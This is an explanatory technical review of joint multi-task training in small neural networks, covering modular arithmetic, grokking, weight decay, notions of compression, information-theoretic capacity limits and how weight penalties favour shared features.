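# Joint Training on Several Tasks: Compression of Learned Solutions and the Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Generalisation in Small Transformers

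## What it means to train on several tasks and to compress a solution

Multi-task learning, or joint training, means training one neural network on several problems at the same time. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them until the formula gives good answers. In joint training, a single set of weights has to work for every problem. Usually one problem, the main task, matters most to whoever builds the network, and the others, the auxiliary tasks, are included in training only to help with it. The practice dates from the 1990s. People use it partly in the hope that the network will be more economical, since tasks that need the same intermediate results can share them, and that it will perform better on inputs that were absent from training.

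Both hopes are hard to check in a large model, because retraining it without one of the tasks takes a lot of compute. Researchers therefore use tiny networks and arithmetic tasks, for which they can compute every correct answer. Addition modulo 97, for example, adds two numbers between 0 and 96 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. Multiplication modulo 97 does the same with the product, so 60 and 50 give 90. Each operation has 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible input pairs and 97 possible answers.

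### A small transformer

The networks are transformers, which work on sequences of tokens. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words, but here they are the numbers 0 to 96. The tokens carry no information about arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) presented each number as a separate abstract symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 13 is next to 14.

The network first looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, which is typically 128 numbers long in networks of this kind. It then adds a second learned vector for the token's position. Without this second vector, a transformer would treat its input as an unordered collection of tokens (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). That would not matter for sums and products, which are the same in any order.

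Attention then moves information between positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. The dot product of token A's query with token B's key determines how much of B's value goes into A's new vector, and the shares are positive and add up to one. Several of these computations, called attention heads, run in parallel. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. It expands the vector to 256 numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and reduces it back to 128. Attention and the feed-forward step together make one layer, and two layers are common. The vector of activations at any point in the network is its representation of the input. Finally, an output layer turns the representation into 97 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network picks the answer with the highest score.

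Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, gives 315,427 parameters for a network of this shape with three tasks. The counting formulas in *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021) show where they sit. With one task:

| Part of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the 97 numbers | 12,416 |
| Embeddings of the two positions | 256 |
| Attention, two layers | 132,096 |
| Feed-forward, two layers | 131,840 |
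| Normalisation (rescaling between steps) | 1,280 |
| Output layer for one task | 12,513 |
| Total | 290,401 |

Adding two more output layers gives exactly Xu's total. A second task therefore adds about 4% more parameters, whereas two separate networks would have 580,802 in total. The shared network is nearly half that size because of its architecture, so the saving is not evidence that training found a compact solution. A network with about 300,000 parameters has much more capacity than it needs for 9,409 pairs.

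### Training, weight decay and grokking

The weights start random. Each of thousands of training steps runs the network on examples, measures its error with a loss (here the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability), and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The experimenter holds back some examples for testing. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained on 1,882 of the 9,409 addition pairs and tested on the other 7,527. Accuracy on the held-out pairs measures generalisation, and guessing would score about 1%.

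One more ingredient matters a great deal in these experiments. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at every step, whatever the data. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the update as

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, α for the learning rate (the step size), ∇f for the gradient of the loss and λ for the rate of decay. Under plain gradient descent this amounts to adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss. Under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the typical size of its past gradients, the equivalence breaks: the rescaling also weakens the penalty on weights with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter took the shrinking out of the rescaled part, and the result, AdamW, is the usual optimiser in the work on small transformers.

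Weight decay settings in this literature are often as high as 1.0, but the decay per step is much smaller because the common software version multiplies the setting by the learning rate, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) explains. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, so a weight with no gradient to restore it halves in about 693 steps.

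Grokking is a late jump to correct answers on unseen examples, long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues, who named it, trained a small transformer on half the table of division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy took nearly a million steps to do the same. Manir and Rupa saw a similar delay with addition in five runs of a one-layer transformer, each from a different random start, or "seed". The network reached 99% on its training pairs by step 4,000 at the latest, but reached 99% on the held-out pairs only between steps 32,000 and 80,000, so a run stopped at step 20,000 would have looked like a network that could only memorise.

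The wait for generalisation depends heavily on the share of the table in the training set. For a task on permutations, Power and colleagues found that when the share was near 25 to 30%, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), a two-layer network of the size counted above, trained on half of the table, passed 95% within 5,000 steps on addition and, separately, on multiplication. For addition modulo 10, which has a much smaller table, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) shows memorisation only narrowly ahead of generalisation.

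Weight decay also affects when the jump happens. With a decay of 0.01, none of Manir and Rupa's transformers generalised within 400,000 steps. With 0.1 all three did, after a mean delay of about 203,000 steps, and with 0.5 the delay fell to about 35,000. Differences above 0.5 are mostly noise. A decay of 5.0 looked best with three seeds, at 24,000 steps, but with five seeds it averaged 50,800, the same as 1.0 with five seeds. Decay is not strictly necessary, since Power and colleagues' division run generalised without it after nearly a million steps.

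### Two ways of setting several tasks

One way to train jointly is to give each task its own output layer, called a task head, on top of layers that all tasks use, called the shared trunk. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, did this with addition and multiplication modulo 97. The model takes two numbers as input, one head outputs their sum and the other their product, and the training loss is the sum of the two heads' losses.

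The alternative is to keep one output and name the task in the input. Power and colleagues wrote each equation as five tokens, one of them for the operation, although they trained on one operation at a time. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) mixed operations in a single training set and used tokens such as add_20 for addition modulo 20. In Park's *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), each input is a short string that names one of seven geometric questions about cities, such as how far apart two of them are.

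Separate heads all compute from the same final representation, so that vector must hold every task's answer at once. If a task token tells the network which task to perform, the final representation can leave out whatever that task does not need.

In the running example, a pair of numbers between 0 and 96 carries 13.2 bits of information, and the sum alone carries 6.6. The sum s and the product p together determine the pair up to order, since the two numbers are the solutions of x² − sx + p = 0 modulo 97. So the final representation of a network trained on both tasks has to keep 12.2 of the 13.2 bits, compared with 6.6 for addition alone.

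Addition and multiplication also favour different arrangements of the embeddings. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to addition, because every such number is a power of one fixed number and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 97, the fixed number can be 5, whose powers run 1, 5, 25, 28, 43 and so on. Addition suggests placing the numbers around a circle in their usual order, while multiplication suggests placing them in the order of these powers. Although the two tasks have nearly the same structure, it is far from obvious that one set of embeddings can serve both efficiently.

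### The old claim: related tasks as a bias

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, argued that extra tasks should help a network generalise because the training signals of related tasks act as an inductive bias. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A network with several outputs on one shared hidden layer tends to learn features that are useful for more than one task. In a simulated road-following problem, Caruana added eight outputs, such as the position of the road's edges, to a network that predicted steering direction. The steering error was 16% lower than that of the best single-task network trained on the same images, though some of the nine tasks did not improve.

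Caruana also tested whether the extra outputs helped for some trivial reason, such as adding noise, by shuffling the extra labels at random among the examples. Shuffling changes only the labels' relation to the main task, and the benefit disappeared. Because shuffled tasks still use part of the network, Caruana also compared against single-task networks of many sizes.

Baxter (2000) formalised the claim in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. If a learner's tasks come from one "environment" and can all be solved with the same unknown set of features, the number of examples needed per task scales as O(a + b/n), where n is the number of tasks, a is what a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures how large the space of possible features is. If a were 100 and b were 10,000, a single task would need on the order of 10,100 examples, while each of a hundred tasks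 would need only about 200. The total across all tasks would still rise, from about 10,100 to 20,000.

These are historical starting points. Caruana's networks had a single hidden layer, and Baxter's theorem assumes that common features exist. The theorem concerns the number of examples and does not cover whether the network that learns from them can be smaller.

### Three meanings of compression

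Papers on joint training often call the result "compressed" or "more compact", and the words cover at least three different things.

Representation compression means that activations vary along fewer directions or carry fewer bits about the input. Manir and Rupa studied the embeddings of a transformer that had grokked addition. They treated the 97 embedding vectors as a sequence running from 0 to 96 and split it into waves of different frequencies. Five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy (the summed squares). One of these was the constant term, which takes up one direction, and the other four take up at most two each, so at most nine of the 97 possible directions held nearly all the energy. This is a single run, but the network had learned only one task, so a compact representation in a jointly trained network is weak evidence that joint training compressed it unless it is compared with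 the single-task version.

Capacity compression means achieving the same performance with fewer parameters. Both and colleagues train networks of many widths and define the minimum model size as the point where a fitted curve reaches 80% of its final accuracy. For some pairs of operations, they report minimum sizes two to seven times smaller under joint training. This minimum depends on the training recipe as much as on the task. A longer run or another optimiser might change it, and a hand-built circuit could be far smaller.

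The remaining sense, description compression, measures how many bits are needed to write down the trained weights without losing performance. At the usual 32 bits per weight, the single-task network above takes about 9.3 million bits. The full addition table takes about 62,000, and the rule fits in a line of code. If rounding the weights to 8 bits left accuracy unchanged, the description would be four times shorter, but this would not show whether a smaller network could be trained from scratch. The measures can also give conflicting results for the same network. Xu could rebuild jointly trained networks from about five directions of their training path, but cutting each weight matrix to half its rank ruined most of them.

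Park finds that networks trained on more tasks resemble each other more, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two sets of representations are. This similarity is different from compression, because two networks can be alike without either being compact. Compact networks can also differ from each other. For example, Manir and Rupa's transformer and a simpler network without attention both learned addition and concentrated their embeddings in a few frequencies, but they shared none of their top five frequencies.

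A more compressed solution does not necessarily generalise better. A network that gives the same answer to every input has the most compressed representation possible and scores about 1%. Xu's three-task runs without weight decay followed a simpler path through the space of weights than the runs that grokked, but never generalised. Generalisation can also improve without compression. In *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026) analyse a setting where the auxiliary task leaves the best solution to the main task unchanged but lowers the error through its effect on the noise of training.

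### Two questions that an experiment can answer

To test whether joint training compresses the solution, an experimenter has to pick one of the three meanings of compression, keep the training recipe fixed, and train the same kind of network with and without the auxiliary task, over several seeds. The strength of the result depends on the baseline. Finding that one network for two tasks is smaller than two separate networks is a weak result, because sharing a trunk is almost enough to produce it. A strong result would be a network that learned both tasks with fewer parameters than the main task needs alone.

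To test fairly whether an added task improves the main task on inputs outside the training set, researchers should give both arms the same main-task examples and tune the single-task arm's size and weight decay separately. Training settings can change the result of a comparison. When Manir and Rupa compared two architectures, the gap in grokking delay went from 2.18-fold to 1.11-fold to 1.90-fold as they changed the settings. Shuffling the extra task's labels, as Caruana did, separates the effect of the task's content from the effect of merely having a second task. Because of grokking, accuracy at a single stopping point can mislead, so the comparison needs the whole accuracy curve, or the number of steps and examples each arm takes to reach a fixed accuracy. The test must also be able to detect negative transfer, where the added task makes the main task worse.

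## Why more tasks leave fewer solutions, and what a limited shared representation can hold

The case for expecting a simpler network from joint training usually starts with counting solutions. For a network of fixed shape, the solution set of task 1, F₁, contains every setting of the weights that performs the task well. F₂ is defined the same way for task 2. A network that performs both tasks well must have weights in both sets, so the joint solution set is their intersection, F₁ ∩ F₂. *Omni-Mol* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a language model for 15 chemistry tasks, states as a theorem that adding tasks gives a solution set that lies inside the old one. The set can stay the same, if every solution to the old tasks also solves the new one, but it cannot grow.

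A network with three weights shows how adding a task reduces the set of solutions. The trunk multiplies the input x by u, one head multiplies the result by a, and the other multiplies it by b. Suppose task 1 is to output 2x and task 2 is to output 3x. Task 1 alone requires au = 2 and leaves b free, so its solutions form a surface in the three-dimensional space of weights. Both tasks together require au = 2 and bu = 3, so their solutions form a curve. The second task therefore removes one dimension of solutions, but the shared weight u can still take any non-zero value.

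The best-known version of this argument is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung and colleagues. They argue more broadly that networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a common representation of the world. One reason they give is the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that there are "fewer representations that are competent for N tasks" than for any smaller number, so more general training should leave fewer possible solutions. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins had earlier called the same idea the contravariance principle, meaning that there are fewer ways to reach a harder goal. Huh and colleagues add that the smaller set of solutions should also generalise better. Park's city experiments, in which networks trained on more tasks came to resemble each other more, are partial evidence for the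 hypothesis.

### Fewer solutions need not be simpler

The counting argument is correct, but it does not show that joint training compresses the solution. Under any measure of a network's complexity, such as its number of parameters or the bits needed to write down its weights, the simplest member of F₁ ∩ F₂ is also a member of F₁, so it cannot be simpler than the simplest member of F₁. In the three-weight network, the smallest sum of squared weights is 4 for solutions to task 1, 6 for solutions to task 2 and about 7.2 for solutions to both.

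The same argument applies to network size. Deleting the second head from a network that does both tasks leaves a smaller network that does the first. So the smallest network for both tasks can never be smaller than the smallest network for either one alone. Sharing can still make a network for both tasks smaller than two separate networks combined (7.2 against 10 in the example).

The smaller minimum sizes that Both and colleagues report under joint training are consistent with this, because their minimum depends on the training recipe and training can miss a small solution that exists. If an added task lets a smaller network succeed, it has made an existing solution easier to find.

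A second task can even reduce representation compression. Adding multiplication to addition modulo 97 raises the information the final representation must hold from 6.6 bits to 12.2, which rules out the most compressed representations.

The overlap does not determine the network's answers on unseen inputs either. A network that has fitted Manir and Rupa's training pairs could in principle fill in the 7,527 held-out sums in 97^7,527 ways, only one of them right. If the network is large enough to store any two tables, adding multiplication with its own head excludes none of the wrong completions, because each is compatible with a correct multiplication table. A task with random labels also shrinks the solution set just as a real one does, but Caruana's extra outputs stopped helping when their labels were shuffled, so the shrinkage alone cannot explain the benefit.

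The argument also needs the assumption that training tends to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues state this separately as the Simplicity Bias Hypothesis, which holds that deep networks favour simple ways of fitting their examples, and that larger networks do so more strongly. They cite explicit penalties such as weight decay, which can penalise one shared feature less than two separate copies, and a tendency towards simplicity that seems to remain without any added penalty. Under this assumption, a second task matters because it changes which solution is simplest. A trunk that memorises sums may be simple enough for addition alone but useless for products, in which case a trunk built on structure common to both tasks can be the simplest that fits both. Joint training should then improve generalisation when the simplest fit to both sets of examples is closer to the true rule than the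 simplest fit to the main task's examples alone. Whether it is depends on the tasks, and having fewer possible solutions does not guarantee it.

### What ordinary training prefers

Training does seem to favour some solutions over others, though simplicity may not be the right name for some of these biases. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains one network after another on the same task and penalises each new one for activity that a linear model could predict from the earlier networks' activity. The later networks still solve the tasks, but they store information in patterns of activity that keep changing, whereas the usual solutions store it in stable patterns. So the tasks have a wider range of solutions than ordinary training suggests. Some of the alternatives also did better than the usual solutions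 on difficult inputs unlike those in training, so the default solution is not always the one that generalises best.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that draw the same single image, some found by an open-ended evolutionary search and others by ordinary gradient training. The gradient-trained networks were far more disorganised inside. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies an even simpler task, in which the network only has to return its input. In the simple models it studies, the noise in gradient training favours pairs of layers that each change the input a good deal and cancel out, rather than the obvious solution in which every layer leaves the input unchanged. Different random starts lead to the same kind of structure.

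Each of these networks learned only one task, so they do not show what adding a second would do. However, they make it hard to assume that training selects simple solutions.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the counting argument into theorems and gives conditions under which the remaining solutions must be partly alike. A unit in a layer counts as used if its non-linearity has a real effect on the task's inputs and the next layer picks up that effect. The difficulty of a task, m, is the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given design can bring the loss below a chosen level. A network that solves two tasks also solves each of them, so adding a task can raise m but never lower it. If two networks solve the same task, and a linear map plus a shift turns one network's representation into the other's at two neighbouring layers, then at least a fraction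 m/d of the first network's units match individual units of the second, where d is the width of the layer. For example, if a task requires 64 used units in a layer of 256, at least a quarter of the layer's units are guaranteed to match.

A further theorem extends the match from the last layer to earlier ones for almost all settings of the weights. It applies only to minimal networks, roughly those in which no unit duplicates the work of others. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks are close to minimal, and whether training avoids the rare weight settings that the theorem excludes.

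The minimality condition matters because spare capacity lets networks that compute the same function represent it differently. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that weight changes that add, duplicate or rescale features can alter a network's representation without changing its function. The more surplus parameters a network has, the more such changes are possible. Yamins and Nayebi also cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues, in which recurrent networks trained from different random starts developed more similar internal dynamics but less similar weights as the tasks got harder. Tighter constraints on what a network computes can therefore coexist with more variation in its weights.

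### The capacity-redundancy inequality

So far, the network has had more capacity than it needs. When the shared representation is too small, an exact result about information applies.

The entropy H of a label is the average number of bits needed to specify it, which is one for a fair coin flip. The mutual information I(Z; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing the representation Z reduces uncertainty about the label Y. For several labels Y₁ to Y_T, one for each of T tasks, the total correlation is

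TC = H(Y₁) + … + H(Y_T) − H(Y₁, …, Y_T).

It is the information that the labels share, measured as the extra bits needed to encode each label separately rather than all of them together. It is zero when the labels are independent.

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, starts from an identity. Write every mutual information as an entropy before seeing Z minus an entropy after, add them up over the tasks, and the result is

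I(Z; Y₁) + … + I(Z; Y_T) = I(Z; all labels) + TC − TC given Z.

The last term is the dependence between the labels that remains once Z is known. It is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. Next, the network computes Z from the input X alone, so Z cannot hold more information about the labels than it holds about X. If that amount is at most C bits, the capacity of the representation, then

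I(Z; Y₁) + … + I(Z; Y_T) ≤ C + TC.

This is the capacity-redundancy inequality. Two coin-flip labels and a one-bit representation show how it works:

| The two labels | Total correlation | Most bits about the labels, added up | A representation that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always identical | 1 | 2 | The coin |
| Agree 89% of the time | 0.5 | 1.5 | The first coin |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | Either coin |

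One stored bit counts twice when the labels are identical, because it determines both, but only once when they are independent, because the other label is left to chance. A representation can also fall below the ceiling. If Z records only whether two independent coins agree, it holds one bit about the pair but nothing about either coin alone. The dependence between the coins given Z is then one bit, which cancels the bit that Z holds, so the sum is zero.

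Khan's result implies that capacity has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Suppose the total correlation stays below some value τ however many tasks there are, and the representation must carry at least b bits about each of T tasks. Then the capacity C must be at least Tb − τ. For example, twenty independent coin flips need 20 bits, so a five-bit representation can hold on average at most a quarter of a bit about each. No training method can prevent negative transfer in that case, because the representation cannot hold all the information the tasks need.

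The inequality is about labels, however, and related tasks do not always have related labels. Addition and multiplication modulo 97 have almost the same structure, but their total correlation is only about 1 bit, compared with 13.2 bits for the two answers encoded separately. The total correlation between the sum and the difference of two numbers modulo 97 is exactly zero, since knowing a + b gives no information about a − b, although the same circular arrangement of the embeddings suits both tasks. Because tasks can share a great deal of computation without sharing any label information, total correlation bounds representation compression but has little to do with whether two tasks can share weights.

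Small arithmetic tasks also fall far below this limit. The final representation of the transformer in the running example consists of 128 numbers, or 4,096 bits at the usual 32-bit precision, and the two answers need 12.2 bits. A real bottleneck must therefore have another cause, such as noise or the limited ways a simple head can read the vector.

### Eight language tasks on a pretrained model

Khan tested the idea on eight English-language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, including judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The network was BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Khan froze its weights and trained only the task heads and adapters, which are small additions to the frozen weight matrices. Khan used an adapter's rank, the number of directions through which it can act, as a stand-in for capacity.

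There were three arrangements with the same total rank: one adapter shared by all eight tasks, one for each cluster of similar tasks, and a private one for each task. Khan formed the clusters by checking which tasks pushed a small trial adapter in similar directions. In theory, clustering pays when it removes more leftover dependence between the labels than the label overlap it gives up. The average scores, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

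| Total rank | Shared | Clustered | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.712 ± 0.009 | 0.723 ± 0.003 | 0.720 ± 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.709 ± 0.009 | 0.721 ± 0.003 | 0.724 ± 0.005 |
| 32 | 0.712 ± 0.010 | 0.722 ± 0.003 | 0.727 ± 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.715 ± 0.011 | 0.720 ± 0.005 | 0.730 ± 0.005 |

Separate adapters scored slightly higher than the shared one throughout, by 0.5 to 1.5 points out of 100. Their intervals overlap or touch the shared adapter's interval, except for private adapters at ranks 16 and 32, and the gap at rank 16 is very small. Each cell had ten runs up to rank 32 and six or seven at rank 64.

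The direction of the result agrees with the theory, but the scores in the shared column do not look limited by capacity. The shared adapter already scored 0.712 at rank 2, and increasing the rank 32-fold barely improved its score. If the eight tasks had been competing for too little capacity, the extra rank should have helped.

Khan's other dataset casts more doubt on limited capacity as the cause of negative transfer. It has short texts with twelve emotion labels, each treated as a separate task. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1. One shared adapter of rank 8 scored 0.702, but reached 0.904 when Khan trained it with PCGrad, a method that removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another's. Clustered adapters reached only 0.827 with more rank, and random clusters did about as well, at 0.824. These baselines come from an earlier version of the experimental set-up, so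 small gaps mean little, but the gain from PCGrad is large. PCGrad left the adapter's capacity unchanged, so most of the negative transfer there came from the way the adapter was trained.

The frozen BERT had learned its features before training on the eight tasks began, so the experiment compares ways of adapting an existing representation. It cannot show whether joint training from scratch would produce a more compact one.

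### Units, bits and competition during training

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, trained much smaller networks from scratch, with one shared hidden layer and two heads. The input was four bits. An identity task asked for one of the bits, and an XOR task asked whether two of them differ. The two tasks in a network always used different bits, so their labels were independent coin flips. Wu and colleagues trained each pairing with 1 to 20 hidden units and 100 random starts:

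| Hidden units | Accuracy, two identity tasks | Accuracy, two XOR tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both pairs of labels contain two bits and have zero total correlation, so the capacity-redundancy inequality is the same for both. However, they needed different numbers of units. Two units were enough for the identity tasks, whereas training became fully reliable for every pairing only at seven. With three units, an XOR task reached about 95% when trained with an identity task and about 87% when trained with another XOR task. The gradients of the two tasks conflicted most at that width, and the conflict mostly weakened as the layer grew but did not disappear.

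Four units are enough for two XOR tasks, because one can build each XOR by hand from two units. At that width, the loss came close to zero in only 53% of runs, averaged over all the pairings. So there is a range of sizes in which a joint solution exists but training often fails to find it.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain how that can happen when some tasks are rarer than others. In their simplified model, a shared encoder of width N serves many unrelated regression tasks. Each task depends on its own features, some more important than others. The best encoder keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by the importance of the feature. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and in each task the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's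 first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059, while the rare task's best feature has 0.05. An encoder of width 4 therefore keeps only the common task's features and learns nothing about the rare task, even though a single unit could capture the rare task's main feature if trained on that task alone.

This is negative transfer from limited capacity, but the effect of the limit depends on the mixture of training data. Simulations with 32 tasks matched the prediction, and training ten times longer did not fix the narrow encoders.

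Huang and colleagues then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with small amounts of two artificial tasks, one of them modular addition on 100 arbitrary tokens. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks and, given enough examples, grokked the addition. Models learned the other task, a comparison of tokens, less well when its examples came in widely spaced batches, even though its overall frequency stayed the same. In a small model, updates from ordinary text overwrite what one batch taught before the next arrives, while a larger model retains more of it. Consistent with this, the gradient from ordinary text often overlapped with the artificial task's direction in a 20-million-parameter model, with an average similarity of 0.10, but was almost perpendicular to it in a 1-billion-parameter model.

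Xu's addition and multiplication heads train on the same pairs of numbers, so neither task is rare. One task could still crowd out the other if it is easier to learn.

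## When weight decay and common variables favour shared features

The idea that a second task changes which solution is simplest is vague without a measure of simplicity. Weight decay provides one for networks with a single hidden layer, where a feature shared by several tasks takes less total weight than separate copies of it. The tasks themselves can also favour sharing when their answers all depend on the same few hidden variables, because one representation of those variables serves every task.

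### What a shared unit costs

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output per task. Each hidden unit multiplies the input x by its input weights w, replaces a negative result with zero (a function called ReLU), and passes the number on through its output weights v, one per task. The unit therefore contributes v · max(0, w·x). Multiplying w by any positive number c and dividing v by c leaves this contribution unchanged, but the unit's sum of squared weights becomes

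c²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/c²,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. The sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, and it is then 2‖w‖‖v‖. Leaving out the factor of 2, which is the same for every unit, a unit costs the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights.

Suppose T tasks need the same feature, each with an output weight of 1, and the input weights have length 1. If all the tasks share one unit, v consists of T ones, so its length is √T, and so is the unit's penalty, leaving out the factor of 2. Separate copies have a penalty of 1 each, or T in total. For four tasks, the penalty is 2 for the shared unit and 4 for the copies. A fifth task would add only 0.24 (√5 − 2) to the shared unit's penalty, but a fifth copy would add 1. With the factor of 2 restored, the same formula gives 2√(2² + 3²) ≈ 7.2 for the earlier network that outputs 2x and 3x.

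*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) extends this to units that are only nearly alike. If two units have similar enough input weights and serve different tasks, merging them always lowers the sum of the training loss and the penalty. How similar they must be depends on the data and the strength of the decay, because merging changes the network's outputs, and the penalty must fall by more than the training loss rises.

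One simulation trained networks with 150 hidden units on 50 examples, each with three outputs generated by a random five-unit network. With weight decay, five units were still active at the end of training, and all three outputs used them. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, 85 units stayed active and the outputs shared few of them. With no penalty, 130 stayed active. Every network learned all three outputs, so the simulation does not compare joint with single-task training. It also took two million training steps.

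Shenouda and colleagues also connect representation compression to capacity compression. If a ReLU layer's activations span p directions and its outputs span q, there is an equally good network with at most p × q units in that layer. In an image classifier with ten outputs, p and q were both about 10, and they cut the layer from 512 units to 99 while accuracy went from 93.91% to 93.90%. They removed the units after training, so the result does not show that a network with 99 units in that layer would have learned the task from scratch.

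### Where sharing stops paying

The saving depends on how much the other tasks already use a feature. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, derive the cost for one main and one auxiliary task. If the auxiliary task puts weight a on a feature and the main task puts weight m on it, the feature costs √(a² + m²). The main task's share is whatever it adds to the cost a that the auxiliary task already incurs:

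| Auxiliary weight a | Extra cost of a main-task weight of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.05 |

The more strongly the weight penalty encourages the main task to reuse the auxiliary task's features, the less it encourages the main task to pick out a few of them. The main task incurs the full penalty for using a feature that the auxiliary task ignores, and almost none for using one that the auxiliary task relies on heavily. Lippl and Lindsey show that the extra penalty behaves locally like mᵖ × a¹⁻ᵖ, where m is the main task's weight on the feature, a is the auxiliary task's weight, and p is between 1 and 2. When p is 1, the auxiliary weight has no effect and the penalty is proportional to m, which favours solutions that use a few features and leave the rest at zero. When p is 2, splitting a weight equally between two similar features halves the penalty, so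 the main task spreads its weight over many features.

They checked these predictions with small ReLU networks, using tasks built from known features. When the two tasks used the same six features, joint training generalised better than training on the main task alone. With partial overlap, joint training also beat a network that could only reuse the auxiliary features, so it had learned some new ones. But when the main task needed only some of the six, training on the auxiliary task first and the main task afterwards could take advantage of that, while joint training could not.

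Joint training can also fail to help when the tasks' features are similar but not identical. When each main-task feature had a cosine similarity of 0.9 to an auxiliary feature, joint training helped only if there were few main-task examples. An exact fit needs a separate unit for each feature, and weight decay penalises both units. Addition and multiplication modulo 97 may have the same problem, since they favour different arrangements of the embeddings.

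Two tasks can also share units without having anything in common. Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, study networks that take one number as input and fit their examples exactly with the smallest possible squared weights. They leave out of the penalty the units' thresholds and a direct linear path from input to output. Four examples for each of two tasks are enough to see the effect:

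| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Task 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each bend in the network's output takes one hidden unit, and its weight decay penalty equals the size of the slope change. For task 1 alone, the network can connect the data points with straight lines, using a bend of 1 at input 1 and another at input 2. It can also stay at 0 until input 1.5 and then rise with slope 2. Both solutions have a penalty of 2, but the first takes two units and the second takes one. Task 2 needs an upward bend at input 1 and a downward bend at input 2. In the joint network, two units can serve both tasks with a penalty of √2 each, or 2.83 in total. Keeping the single bend for task 1 would take a third unit and raise the total to 4. Joint training therefore connects the data points with straight lines for both tasks. It uses two units, compared with three for two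 separate networks and one for task 1 alone.

Nakhleh and colleagues prove that with two or more tasks, whatever they are, the solution with the smallest weight-decay penalty almost always connects neighbouring training points with straight lines. They also trained networks on five points from three random initialisations. The networks learned three different curves when trained on a single task, but all three connected the points with straight lines when a second task with random labels was added.

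So even a meaningless task can reduce the solution set to a single function and change the main task's answers on unseen inputs. In the example above, the answer at input 1.5 goes from 0 to 0.5. Whether that is an improvement depends on the true function.

With many tasks, the penalty on any one task's weights becomes approximately quadratic, which is the case p = 2. The network may then use few units overall, while each task uses nearly all of them. These results describe the solution with the lowest penalty, and it is still unknown whether gradient training always reaches it.

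### Several tasks that depend on the same variables

Suppose that an input contains r hidden variables and that the answer to each task is a weighted sum of them. With T tasks, the answers together vary along at most r directions, and along at most T because there are only T of them. If the tasks are in general position, meaning that none is redundant before it has to be, the number is exactly min(T, r). Linear task heads can only read directions that the shared representation contains, so the representation needs at least min(T, r) dimensions, and that many are enough. For r = 3:

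| Tasks | Dimensions of one shared representation | Dimensions per task | Dimensions of separate representations, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 |

The total number of dimensions rises until the third task and then stays constant. The ten-task network's representation is compressed compared with ten separate networks put together, which have far more dimensions, but not compared with a network for one task, which has a third as many.

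The gain is clearer for new tasks. Once the representation holds all three variables, learning another task of the same kind requires fitting only three weights, however large the input is.

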